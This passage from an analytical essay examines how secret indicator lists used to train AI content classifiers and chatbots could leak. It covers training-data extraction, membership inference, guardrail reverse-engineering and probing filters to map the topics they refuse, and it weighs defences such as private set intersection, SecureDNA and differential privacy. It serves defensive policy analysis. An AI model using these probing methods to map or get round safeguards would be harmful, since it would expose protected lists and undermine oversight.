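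Refusal examples are a closer comparison, because they are part of a chatbot's fine-tuning. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, studied OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public. They had it generate a million samples and searched its 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the one closest in meaning to each sample. Many samples were near-copies. One reproduced a multiple-choice maths question with the same sum and correct answer but different wrong options. Comparing the texts letter by letter would have missed at least nine-tenths of such cases. The technique requires control over the formatting around a chat, which users of closed models normally lack, so it does not immediately apply to those models.

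Leaking a near-copy of an entry on an indicator list is nearly as bad as leaking the exact entry. A rival who reads "how long should I steep the malt in smoked pear juice?" learns about the pear juice even if the guild's engineer wrote "soak" instead of "steep".

### Membership inference

In membership inference, the tester already has a candidate, such as "smoked pear juice", and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. Most methods look at the probability the model assigns to the text, since an unusually high one suggests that the text was in its training data. Researchers usually report AUC, the chance that a method scores a random item from the training data higher than a random item from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

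These methods work poorly on large language models. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on OLMo 2, and the best AUC was 0.68. Where possible, it matched the texts inside and outside the training data for quality, date and vocabulary, because methods in earlier tests had succeeded merely by recognising newer writing. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) put far more effort into each target, training over 4,000 comparison models in all, but the AUC still stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions.

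List entries are shorter than most of the texts in these studies, but *EL-MIA* (2025) covers short sensitive items. On a model with 410 million parameters, the best method identified about 8% of the items that had been in the training data while wrongly picking 5% of the others. If the guild's 50 ingredients were among 10,000 candidates, a method with those rates would pick about four of the 50 and about 500 wrong ones. Picking 5% of the candidates at random would find two or three of the 50.

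### Short lists, seen once or reworded

Most successful extraction involves text that appeared many times in a model's training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that models memorised less when developers had removed duplicates from that data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, measured the effect of repetition directly by inserting texts into training data a chosen number of times. The table gives the best AUC from four membership inference methods on their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens.

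| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-known books | Invented biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the guild's list appeared once among billions of web pages, a tester would do little better than guess, and the model would be unlikely to recite the list. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes memorisation after one exposure as largely an illusion, because the model can fill in predictable words without having memorised them. A model with 6.9 billion parameters retained at most about 12 tokens of a text it had seen once. That is too few to reproduce a page, but probably enough for a phrase such as "rye malt with smoked pear juice".

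A developer that trains on a list, however, writes many examples from each entry. If engineers make 300 prompts from 50 entries and train on them for three rounds, each entry appears 18 times in various wordings. Reworded copies seem to count too, since *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes some memorisation to near-duplicates. Even one extra exposure can raise the AUC, which went from 0.620 to 0.744 when Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

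Timing makes this worse because refusal training comes at the end. Wei and colleagues found that a model forgot text inserted only in the first quarter of training but memorised more when the text came in the last quarter. The numbers in the table therefore don't apply directly to a list, but the row for 16 copies is probably a better guide than the row for one.

Rewording the entries may not help. Wei and colleagues also trained models on several paraphrases of each invented biography and could still retrieve the personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times, a tester who knew only the person's name had more success with the larger of these models than with one trained on exact copies. In contrast, a model trained on paraphrased exam questions could not answer the originals. An indicator simply links a detail to a warning, so it seems more like a biographical fact than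 an exam answer, but nobody appears to have tested this.

It is harder to recover training text from a content classifier than from a chatbot because a classifier produces labels instead of sentences. Elmahdy, Inan and Sim (2022), in *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification*, inserted a sequence of ten random words 100 times in the training data of a model that sorts Reddit posts by forum. They tried to recover the end of the sequence from its beginning and the model's scores. In nine runs out of ten, the last word was among their 100 best guesses. They recovered the last two words in three runs and the last three in none. With ten copies instead of 100, they found the last word in one run out of ten.

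Random words are irrelevant to sorting posts, though, whereas a content classifier learns to detect indicators. These results are good evidence that outsiders will struggle to reconstruct the training prompts, but not that they will struggle to find out which topics trigger the classifier.

### Copying a model from its answers

In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that customers could copy models that companies such as Amazon offered as online services. Some could be solved with school algebra. A logistic regression multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. A model that checks for 50 ingredients has 51 unknown numbers, the 50 weights and the constant. Each exact probability gives one equation, so 51 well-chosen queries reveal the whole model. A service that returns only yes or no reveals much less per answer.

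Modern content classifiers have far too many weights for this method, so someone who wants to copy one trains a second model to imitate its answers. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports that this can closely approximate a chatbot safeguard's rules with modest resources.

A copy is most reliable on questions similar to those used to make it. If the rival never asked about smoked fruit, the copy may well treat pear juice as harmless whether or not the original does.

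### How much yes and no can reveal

Suppose a rival has a catalogue of 10,000 ingredients and knows that the guild's 50 are among them. The amount of information needed to pick out the right 50 is

log₂ [10,000! ÷ (50! × 9,950!)] ≈ 450 bits.

A yes-or-no answer can give at most one bit, because at best it halves the number of remaining possibilities. The rival therefore needs at least about 450 answers, no matter what the questions are.

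That minimum assumes perfect answers and questions for which yes and no are equally likely. If the rival asks about one ingredient at a time, 99.5% of the answers are no and an answer supplies only about 0.045 bits on average, so the rival has to go through nearly the whole catalogue. If 5% of the answers are wrong at random, the minimum rises to about 630 questions. If the filter instead returns a score from 1 to 100, an answer can carry up to 6.6 bits, and the minimum falls to 68.

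None of these numbers is large for a computer program, so the limit offers little protection against someone who has the right catalogue. It offers even less when the rival doesn't need the whole list. A rival who asked about ingredients in random order would find a first entry after about 196 questions on average. A copyist needs only one answer if he already plans to use smoked pear juice and just wants to know whether the guild is watching for it.

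Having the right candidates matters much more. If each entry is a pair of ingredients, the same catalogue gives about 50 million candidates. The theoretical minimum rises only from 450 answers to about 1,065, but a rival who tries one pair at a time would need about 980,000 questions on average to find the first entry. If the catalogue leaves out pears, no number of answers will reveal the pear juice. So people who already know the field well enough to ask good questions learn the most from a filter, while novices, who have the most to gain from the experts' judgement, learn far less.

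### Why a reliable, visible filter discloses its topics

A good filter reacts to the topics on its list and ignores the rest, so users who can see its reactions can tell whether a given topic is on the list. The developer cannot make the filter more accurate without making each reaction more informative about the list.

In the guild's case, 0.5% of the catalogue is on the list. If the filter reacts to 95% of the listed ingredients, the chance that an ingredient it reacts to is on the list depends on how often it reacts to unlisted ones.

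| Unlisted ingredients that set off the filter | Chance that an ingredient that sets it off is listed |
|---|---|
| 3.7% | 11% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 83% |

The first row uses the highest false-positive rate compatible with the test of the nuclear content classifier. At that rate, a single reaction is weak evidence that an item is on the list. A rate of 0.1% would be much better for innocent customers, but a single reaction would then come close to confirming that the item is listed.

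*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) offers some experimental support for this. It tests a method meant to list everything that a model refuses to discuss. On Tulu 3, an open model whose published training data teaches it to refuse 36 topics, the method found 30 or 31 of them (the paper gives both figures) within 1,000 prompts. Asking the model directly for a list found 77% of the topics. Many were broad, such as privacy and misinformation, and anyone could have guessed them, so this is weak evidence about precise technical entries. A better comparison is a DeepSeek model whose developer had not published its refusal training. The method found politically censored subjects in that model that direct questions had missed.

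A filter's reaction to a topic doesn't explain why the topic matters. From a reaction to smoked pear juice alone, a rival can't learn how much to use, when to add it or whether it belongs in the rye loaf at all. For a nuclear indicator, that missing explanation may be the most valuable part. But the rival in the guild's case already has the rest of the recipe and lacks only the fruit, so learning that the fruit is on the list is enough to complete it.

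A single reaction from a trained content classifier or chatbot doesn't prove that an item is on the list. A classifier also reacts to things that nobody listed, and might flag smoked apple juice because it resembles smoked pear. A chatbot may refuse a question because of the company's own policies, and the user often can't tell which rule applied. This uncertainty offers little protection if the rival only wants to narrow the search, since a reaction to smoked apple still points towards smoked fruit.

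The argument depends on the user noticing that the filter was triggered. If the company only records the conversation for later review and the chatbot answers as usual, the rival learns nothing about the filter from that answer. A block or refusal withholds the answer but shows the rival that the request triggered the filter.

### Open weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can limit questions, hide scores and replace the model. None of this is possible once anyone can download the weights. Someone who has downloaded them can ask any number of questions without the developer's knowledge, read exact probabilities, and train the model further. That training can restore what filtering removed, as the experiment with the biological model Evo 2 suggested.

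The holder can often compare the model with an earlier version too. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models that had each been fine-tuned on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They fed unrelated text to each model and its original version and compared the numbers each produced internally. An AI agent given these comparisons identified the broad subject, or something close to it, for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the two versions. The first agent also scored highly for detail on 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

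The broad subject of a nuclear content classifier is not secret, so the relevant figures are the lower ones for detail. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the traces, and all 33 models generate text, so a separate content classifier might reveal less, though probably still something. *Deconstructing Classifiers* (Elmahdy and Salem, 2023) used a text classifier's weights to narrow down one missing word in a training sentence. At best, this cut the number of candidates by a factor of 50, from the full vocabulary of 22,413 words to about 450.

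Developers already release content classifiers with open weights. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses three of them in its experiments, Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Nothing public indicates that any of the three contains a government's controlled list. If a developer trained a classifier on such a list and released the weights, it would be giving everyone material derived from the list, whatever the legal status of the weights.

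A developer that releases a model's weights cannot take back the material in them. Meta cannot remove the Harry Potter book from the copies of Llama 3.1 70B on other people's computers. By contrast, Ahmed and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface by late November 2025, so an ordinary user could not have repeated the Harry Potter experiment there. Anyone who fails to extract a list from open weights today can keep the file and try again with better methods. In five years, researchers went from recovering scattered passages of GPT-2's training data to recovering whole books from commercial models, and a nuclear indicator stays useful for much longer than that.

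Removing the list from a model before release is not yet reliable either. Wei and colleagues tried three methods for making a model forget chosen texts. None made the model match one that had never seen the texts without also damaging its knowledge of similar material. Tests before release would show only that current extraction methods fail. If a list has to stay secret for thirty years, the agency should keep it out of open weights, even if withholding the list is the only way the CUI rules allow it to do so.

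## Ways to use a list without exposing it

If an agency withholds its list, the list stays safe but the developer has to guess what worries the experts. Some methods give the developer much of the list's benefit while revealing less of it. Different methods protect against different people, and most make the safeguard slower, less accurate or harder for an innocent customer to challenge.

### Giving the developer less than the full list

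The agency could keep the list and answer queries about it, as TSA does for airlines under Secure Flight. The developer would send a conversation and get back a label, "concerning" or "benign". The developer's engineers could not accidentally leak the list, and anyone who stole its models would find nothing from the list in them. But the developer would send whatever its customers typed, while an airline sends TSA only a few personal details. Many customers would object to a weapons agency reading their chats, and US law limits when some communications companies may voluntarily give the government the contents of messages. The agency would also need to keep servers running around the clock, and the developer would have to decide what its chatbot does when those servers fail.

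A broad first check reduces the number of conversations that the agency sees. In the bakers' guild example, the chatbot company could look for rye malt with any fruit juice, which flags 300 conversations in 100,000, and pass only those to the guild. The guild would then search them for smoked pear juice and find the same 18 copyists that the company would have found if it had known the secret. But the guild would read all 300 conversations, of which only 19 come from copyists (the precise search misses one) and 281 from innocent bakers.

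The company could also run the second check itself, on an isolated machine operated by a few approved employees. No conversation would then leave the company, and the security standard for controlled information would apply to that machine instead of every server that handles chats. This seems the best of the organisational designs for a precise list, although an intruder or a dishonest employee could still reach the machine.

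Alternatively, the agency could share only synthetic examples instead of the list, like the prompts NNSA supplied for the nuclear test. This hides the experts' reasons and any entries that the examples omit, but an engineer who reads enough labelled examples can reconstruct much of the rest. The agency could also add decoys, which are harmless details that it labels concerning. If there were as many decoys as real entries, someone who recovered everything would know only that each item had an even chance of being real. Decoys have to be details that innocent people rarely mention, or they will cause false alarms. They would do little to confuse an expert, who may see at once which details matter.

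Broadening the indicators limits the damage from every kind of leak, but it also causes more false alarms, so it works best when someone makes a second, more precise check.

Expiry dates are less useful for weapons indicators than for the names FinCEN sends to banks, but the agency can still set a deadline for destroying copies. It could require the developer to delete its labelled examples after training and retire the content classifier after two years. Such a rule might have removed the no-fly list from CommuteAir's test server, but it can't delete a copy that someone has already taken.

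### Showing the customer less

Keeping the content classifier on the developer's servers hides its weights and exact scores from customers. The other product controls depend on this, but it means the developer can't offer the same safeguard in an offline app or an open-weight model. Employees and intruders may still reach the files.

The developer could use the list to flag questions silently for reviewers rather than to trigger visible refusals, while the chatbot responds as it would without the list. But the chatbot might then answer a harmful question before anyone reviews it. As a compromise, the chatbot could refuse questions under a published policy written without using the list, and the developer could use the list only for silent flags. The chatbot would still answer any dangerous question that only the list would have caught, so the agency has to decide for each entry whether preventing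 the answer matters more than hiding the entry.

Reviewers can also reveal the list by suspending accounts. Suppose a rival has a catalogue of 10,000 ingredients, 50 of them on the guild's list. If the company suspended an account immediately after each flagged question, the rival could test ingredients one at a time. If reviewers instead checked each account after every 138 questions and suspended it if any of them matched, the rival would learn less. A random batch of 138 ingredients has about an even chance of containing a listed one (0.995^138 ≈ 0.5), so each decision would give the rival about one bit of information. Finding the whole list takes at least 450 bits, so the rival would need about 62,000 questions instead of about 10,000, and would lose about 225 accounts. But a rival who only wanted to check pear juice would still need just one account.

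Losing 225 accounts is a serious obstacle only if each requires a verified identity, because accounts that require just an email address are easy to replace. Limits on the number of questions are also weak without identity checks, since someone can divide the questions among many accounts. The developer could verify only customers who want detailed help with a sensitive subject. It should then require verification for a broad published topic, such as nuclear engineering, because a check that appeared only for listed details would reveal them.

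Identity checks exclude some legitimate users, including people without an institutional affiliation or acceptable documents, and they leave the company holding personal records that might leak. They also do little against a government that can supply real people with genuine documents.

### Private set intersection

A hashed list is easy to decode because anyone can hash guesses and compare the results. In the NIST talk *Implementing PSI*, Trieu (2025) described exchanging ordinary hashes as insecure for this reason. Private set intersection (PSI) is a safer way for two parties to find the items their lists share without revealing the rest. NIST's *Private Set Intersection (PSI) and other Private Set Operations (PSO)* gives an example in which Alice has the letters of "private" and Bob has those of "secret". Alice learns that they share r, t and e, but not that Bob also has s and c.

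One standard method uses powers. Suppose the chatbot company wants to know whether pear is on the guild's list. Both sides use the same public rule to turn ingredients into numbers, and pear becomes 3. They keep only the remainder after dividing by 23 in all the arithmetic.

1. The company picks a secret power, 4. It computes 3^4 = 81, which leaves 12, and sends 12 to the guild.
2. The guild raises 12 to its own secret power, 7, which leaves 16, and sends that back.
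3. The company raises 16 to the power 3, which leaves 2. This cancels its own secret power, because these numbers repeat every 11 powers and 4 × 3 is one more than 11.
4. The guild also sends every item on its list raised to the power 7. Pear appears there as 3^7, which leaves 2, so the company finds a match.

The guild saw only the number 12, which could stand for any ingredient. The company received the list in a form that lets it test guesses only with the guild's help. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret powers by trying them all, but real systems use numbers so large that this is infeasible, and they are still quick. In the comparison Trieu presented, the faster methods matched two lists of 256 items in a fraction of a second.

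The method hides the items that do not match, but each match reveals an item on the list. If the company entered a whole cookbook, it would learn which of the book's ingredients are on the list. The guild therefore has to limit how many items the company may enter.

### How SecureDNA screens an order

SecureDNA, a free system launched by a nonprofit foundation in late 2022, applies similar mathematics to DNA orders. It hides both the customer's sequence, which may be a trade secret, and the list of hazards, which could help someone evade detection. In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) worked out the system's procedure partly from its source code.

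1. The customer sends an order to a DNA company. The company's software turns short pieces of the sequence into numbers and disguises each one with a secret power, as in step 1 above.
2. The software sends the disguised numbers to several key servers. Each holds a share of the system's secret key, applies it and returns the result.
3. The software combines the results and removes its own disguise. This leaves a keyed code for each piece.
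4. The software sends the codes to a database that holds the hazards in the same keyed form. The database reports any matches.
5. The company accepts or refuses the order.

The guild could split its secret power of 7 in a similar way, giving 2 to one server and 5 to another. The first would turn 12 into 6, and the second would turn it into 18. Multiplying these gives 108, which leaves a remainder of 16. This is the same answer as before, but neither server holds the 7. SecureDNA uses a more flexible method called Shamir secret sharing, in which a set number of shares is enough to use the key, but fewer reveal nothing about it.

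The DNA company sees the order but not the list, the key servers receive only disguised numbers, and the database handles only codes. The German hacker decoded the router file at home, but a thief who copied this database could not do the same, because every guess would have to go through the key servers. The servers can count the guesses and stop responding.

Sherman and colleagues found a weakness in these limits, though they did not break the cryptography. The servers could not verify which company was contacting them, so a compromised server could pass off its own queries as an honest company's. The researchers considered the risk low, and version 1.1.0 of the software fixed the flaw. SecureDNA's team told the researchers that it relies mainly on monitoring to catch unusual behaviour. The team also periodically changes which variants of each hazard are in the database, so that anything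 an attacker learns about the variants goes out of date.

The two groups disagreed about how much the secrecy matters. SecureDNA's team thought it fairly unimportant because public documents already describe most known hazards, so only a few recent discoveries would need hiding. Sherman and colleagues considered it an important goal and pointed out that a much simpler system would be enough if secrecy weren't required. Before paying for cryptography, an agency should ask how much secrecy matters for its indicator list. The answer may differ, because the selection of indicators can be sensitive even when every fact is public.

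According to Sherman and colleagues, the system screens orders in near real time. They reviewed its security and not its biology, so their analysis doesn't include rates of missed hazards or false alarms. False alarms depend mostly on how carefully the curators choose the pieces of DNA on the list, because harmless organisms share stretches of DNA with dangerous ones. Chance matches should be very rare. A piece 30 letters long has 4^30, or about 1.15 quintillion, possible sequences, so even against a list of a billion pieces, a random order of 1,000 letters would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a match.

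### Why conversation is harder to match

DNA has four letters, and their order largely determines what a sequence does. A 30-letter piece has 90 variants with one letter changed and 3,915 with two, so a computer can easily list them all. Listing variants still has limits, as shown when screening software missed toxins that AI had redesigned.

People can phrase the same question in many ways. If a question links five ideas, each with 20 common wordings, and the ideas can come in any order, there are 384 million versions (20^5 × 120). Adding other words, switching languages or spreading the question over several messages creates even more. Exact matching would miss nearly all of them. Matching single words would catch more, but it would also flag every student who used one of those words.

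Cryptographers have developed "fuzzy" versions of private set intersection, which find items that are close rather than identical. The versions Trieu described measure closeness as a numerical distance, which suits fingerprints or map positions. They are slower than exact matching, and protecting them against participants who break the rules is still an open problem. A developer could represent each conversation's meaning as a list of numbers and compare the lists. But a historian's question about the Manhattan Project may be closer in meaning to a bomb designer's question than two bomb designers' questions are to each other. Distance alone does not make the distinction between them that a content classifier is designed to make.

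In principle, the developer and the agency could run a whole content classifier under encryption, so that the developer never sees the classifier and the agency never sees the conversation. This takes far more computing than an ordinary classifier, which makes it unattractive for millions of chats a day, but it could be practical for the few hundred flagged by a broad first check.

### What differential privacy can hide

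Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result, such as a trained model, can depend on any one item in the data behind it. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in a single example, and let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

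Epsilon (ε) limits how much the one example can raise the probability of any result. At ε = 0 the example makes no difference, and at ε = 2 it can make a result up to e², or about 7.4, times as likely. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases that break this limit. Developers usually meet the condition by capping how much any one example can change the model at each training step and then adding random noise.

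Google's VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most about one in 9 billion for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Ignoring δ, a rival who initially saw a 0.5% chance that a particular sequence was in the training data could raise that estimate to only about 3.6% by studying the model. In the model's technical report, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of training text and detected no memorised passages.

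This protection applies to single examples. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that it has essentially not learned a fact that appeared in only one training sequence, but can generally supply a fact that appeared in many. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested the model on passages that recur often in a public collection of training text. The model reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for a larger Google model trained on similar data without differential privacy.

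An indicator appears in many examples by design. If the chatbot company writes 300 prompts from the guild's 50 entries, each entry appears in six of them. The limits multiply across prompts, so an ε of 2 for one prompt becomes 12 for all six. The same rival's estimate that pear juice is on the list could then rise from 0.5% to 99.9% without breaking the guarantee.

The company could set a stricter limit that covers all six prompts together, but the content classifier would then stop working. Suppose that without those prompts it would flag 0.1% of questions about smoked pear juice. With ε = 2 for the whole entry, it could flag at most 0.74% of them, again ignoring δ. Flagging 94.8%, the detection rate in the nuclear test, would require an ε of at least 6.85, since e^6.85 is about 948. Better training methods can't avoid this, because a classifier that detects pear juice only after learning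 about it must behave differently from one that never learned about it.

Dwork (2011), one of the inventors of differential privacy, illustrates the distinction with a smoker named Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They would have risen whether or not she took part, so the harm comes from the finding, not from her participation. Differential privacy protects Mary's participation but lets the researchers publish the finding, whereas with an indicator list the finding itself must stay secret.

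The technique could still help with rare details. If an engineer accidentally included a correct weapon detail in one invented prompt, differential privacy would keep the model from learning much from it. It could also protect customers if the developer trained on real conversations. But it would make the model worse. VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recent articles about AI. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims it then generated were correct. With an ε of 8, 31.6% were correct, slightly below the 32.9% of the original model, which had never seen the articles. Differential privacy also protects only what comes out of the training. According to a presentation of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating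 Differential Privacy Guarantees*, it doesn't necessarily protect the stored data if someone hacks the server.

### Challenging a decision based on a hidden list

Most of these designs make mistakes harder to find. In the earlier example where only nuclear conversations could trigger false flags, about four flags in five were wrong. If users aren't told about flags, a physics student may lose an account or be reported to the authorities without knowing which question caused it. Outside researchers cannot check whether the content classifier flags people who write in Persian more often than people who write in English. With encrypted matching, even the company may be unable to see why an item matched.

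Defenders of secrecy can reply that reviewing a decision doesn't require publishing the criteria. A reviewer with access to the list can reread the conversation and tell the customer the outcome and the general subject. The no-fly list is a precedent. In 2014 a federal court in Oregon found its appeal procedure inadequate because it did not tell travellers whether or why they were on the list. The government now tells US citizens and permanent residents whether they are on it, and sometimes gives them an unclassified summary of the reasons, but the list as a whole remains secret.

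SecureDNA can settle some disputes in advance by letting a biosafety officer give a scientist a signed digital token that names the hazardous sequences the scientist may order. The scientist then confirms each order with a one-time code. A chatbot developer could similarly clear a reactor engineer to discuss a restricted subject after checking the engineer's employer. For outside researchers, an approved auditor could run test conversations in several languages and publish only the error rates.

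Appeals reveal a little about the list, since a rival could appeal deliberately to confirm that an ingredient was on it. The developer can reduce this risk by verifying who is appealing and giving everyone the same general reason. The harder problem is that people cannot appeal a flag they do not know about. It seems reasonable to notify customers whenever a flag leads to a suspension or another penalty, unless doing so would endanger an investigation, and to have an auditor check a random sample of the remaining flags.

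### Which design helps against whom

The table covers four parties that might expose or learn the list: an employee who mishandles a file, a thief who copies a model's weights, a curious user with an ordinary account, and a foreign government that can break into servers, recruit staff and run many accounts. Its ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Design | Careless employee | Thief of weights | Curious user | State adversary |
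|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency keeps the list and answers queries | Strong | Strong | None if the results are visible | Some; it must attack the agency instead |
| Precise list on one isolated machine | Some; few people have access | Strong, unless the thief reaches that machine | None if the results are visible | Some |
| Synthetic examples with decoys | Some | Some | Some | Little; its experts may spot the decoys |
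| Broader indicators | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Expiry dates | Some; fewer old copies | Little | None | Little |
| Content classifier on the developer's servers | None | Some; the thief must break in | Hides weights and scores, not reactions | Little |
| Silent flags | None | None | Strong, unless reviewers' actions give flags away | Some |
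| Query limits and account checks | None | None | Some | Little |
| Keyed matching, as in SecureDNA | Strong | Strong; there are no weights to steal | Some, with query limits | Some; it must break into several servers |
| Differential privacy | None | Single examples only | Single examples only | Single examples only |

A developer that can afford only a few of these measures should probably start with those that guard against careless employees. They are cheap, mainly isolating the precise list and deleting spare copies, and CommuteAir's test server shows that such leaks happen. A state adversary is much harder to stop, but its gain would depend on what it already knows. A government with its own nuclear weapons programme already knows the physics and would learn mainly what American experts watch for, while one without a programme could learn which parts of the public literature to study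 first.
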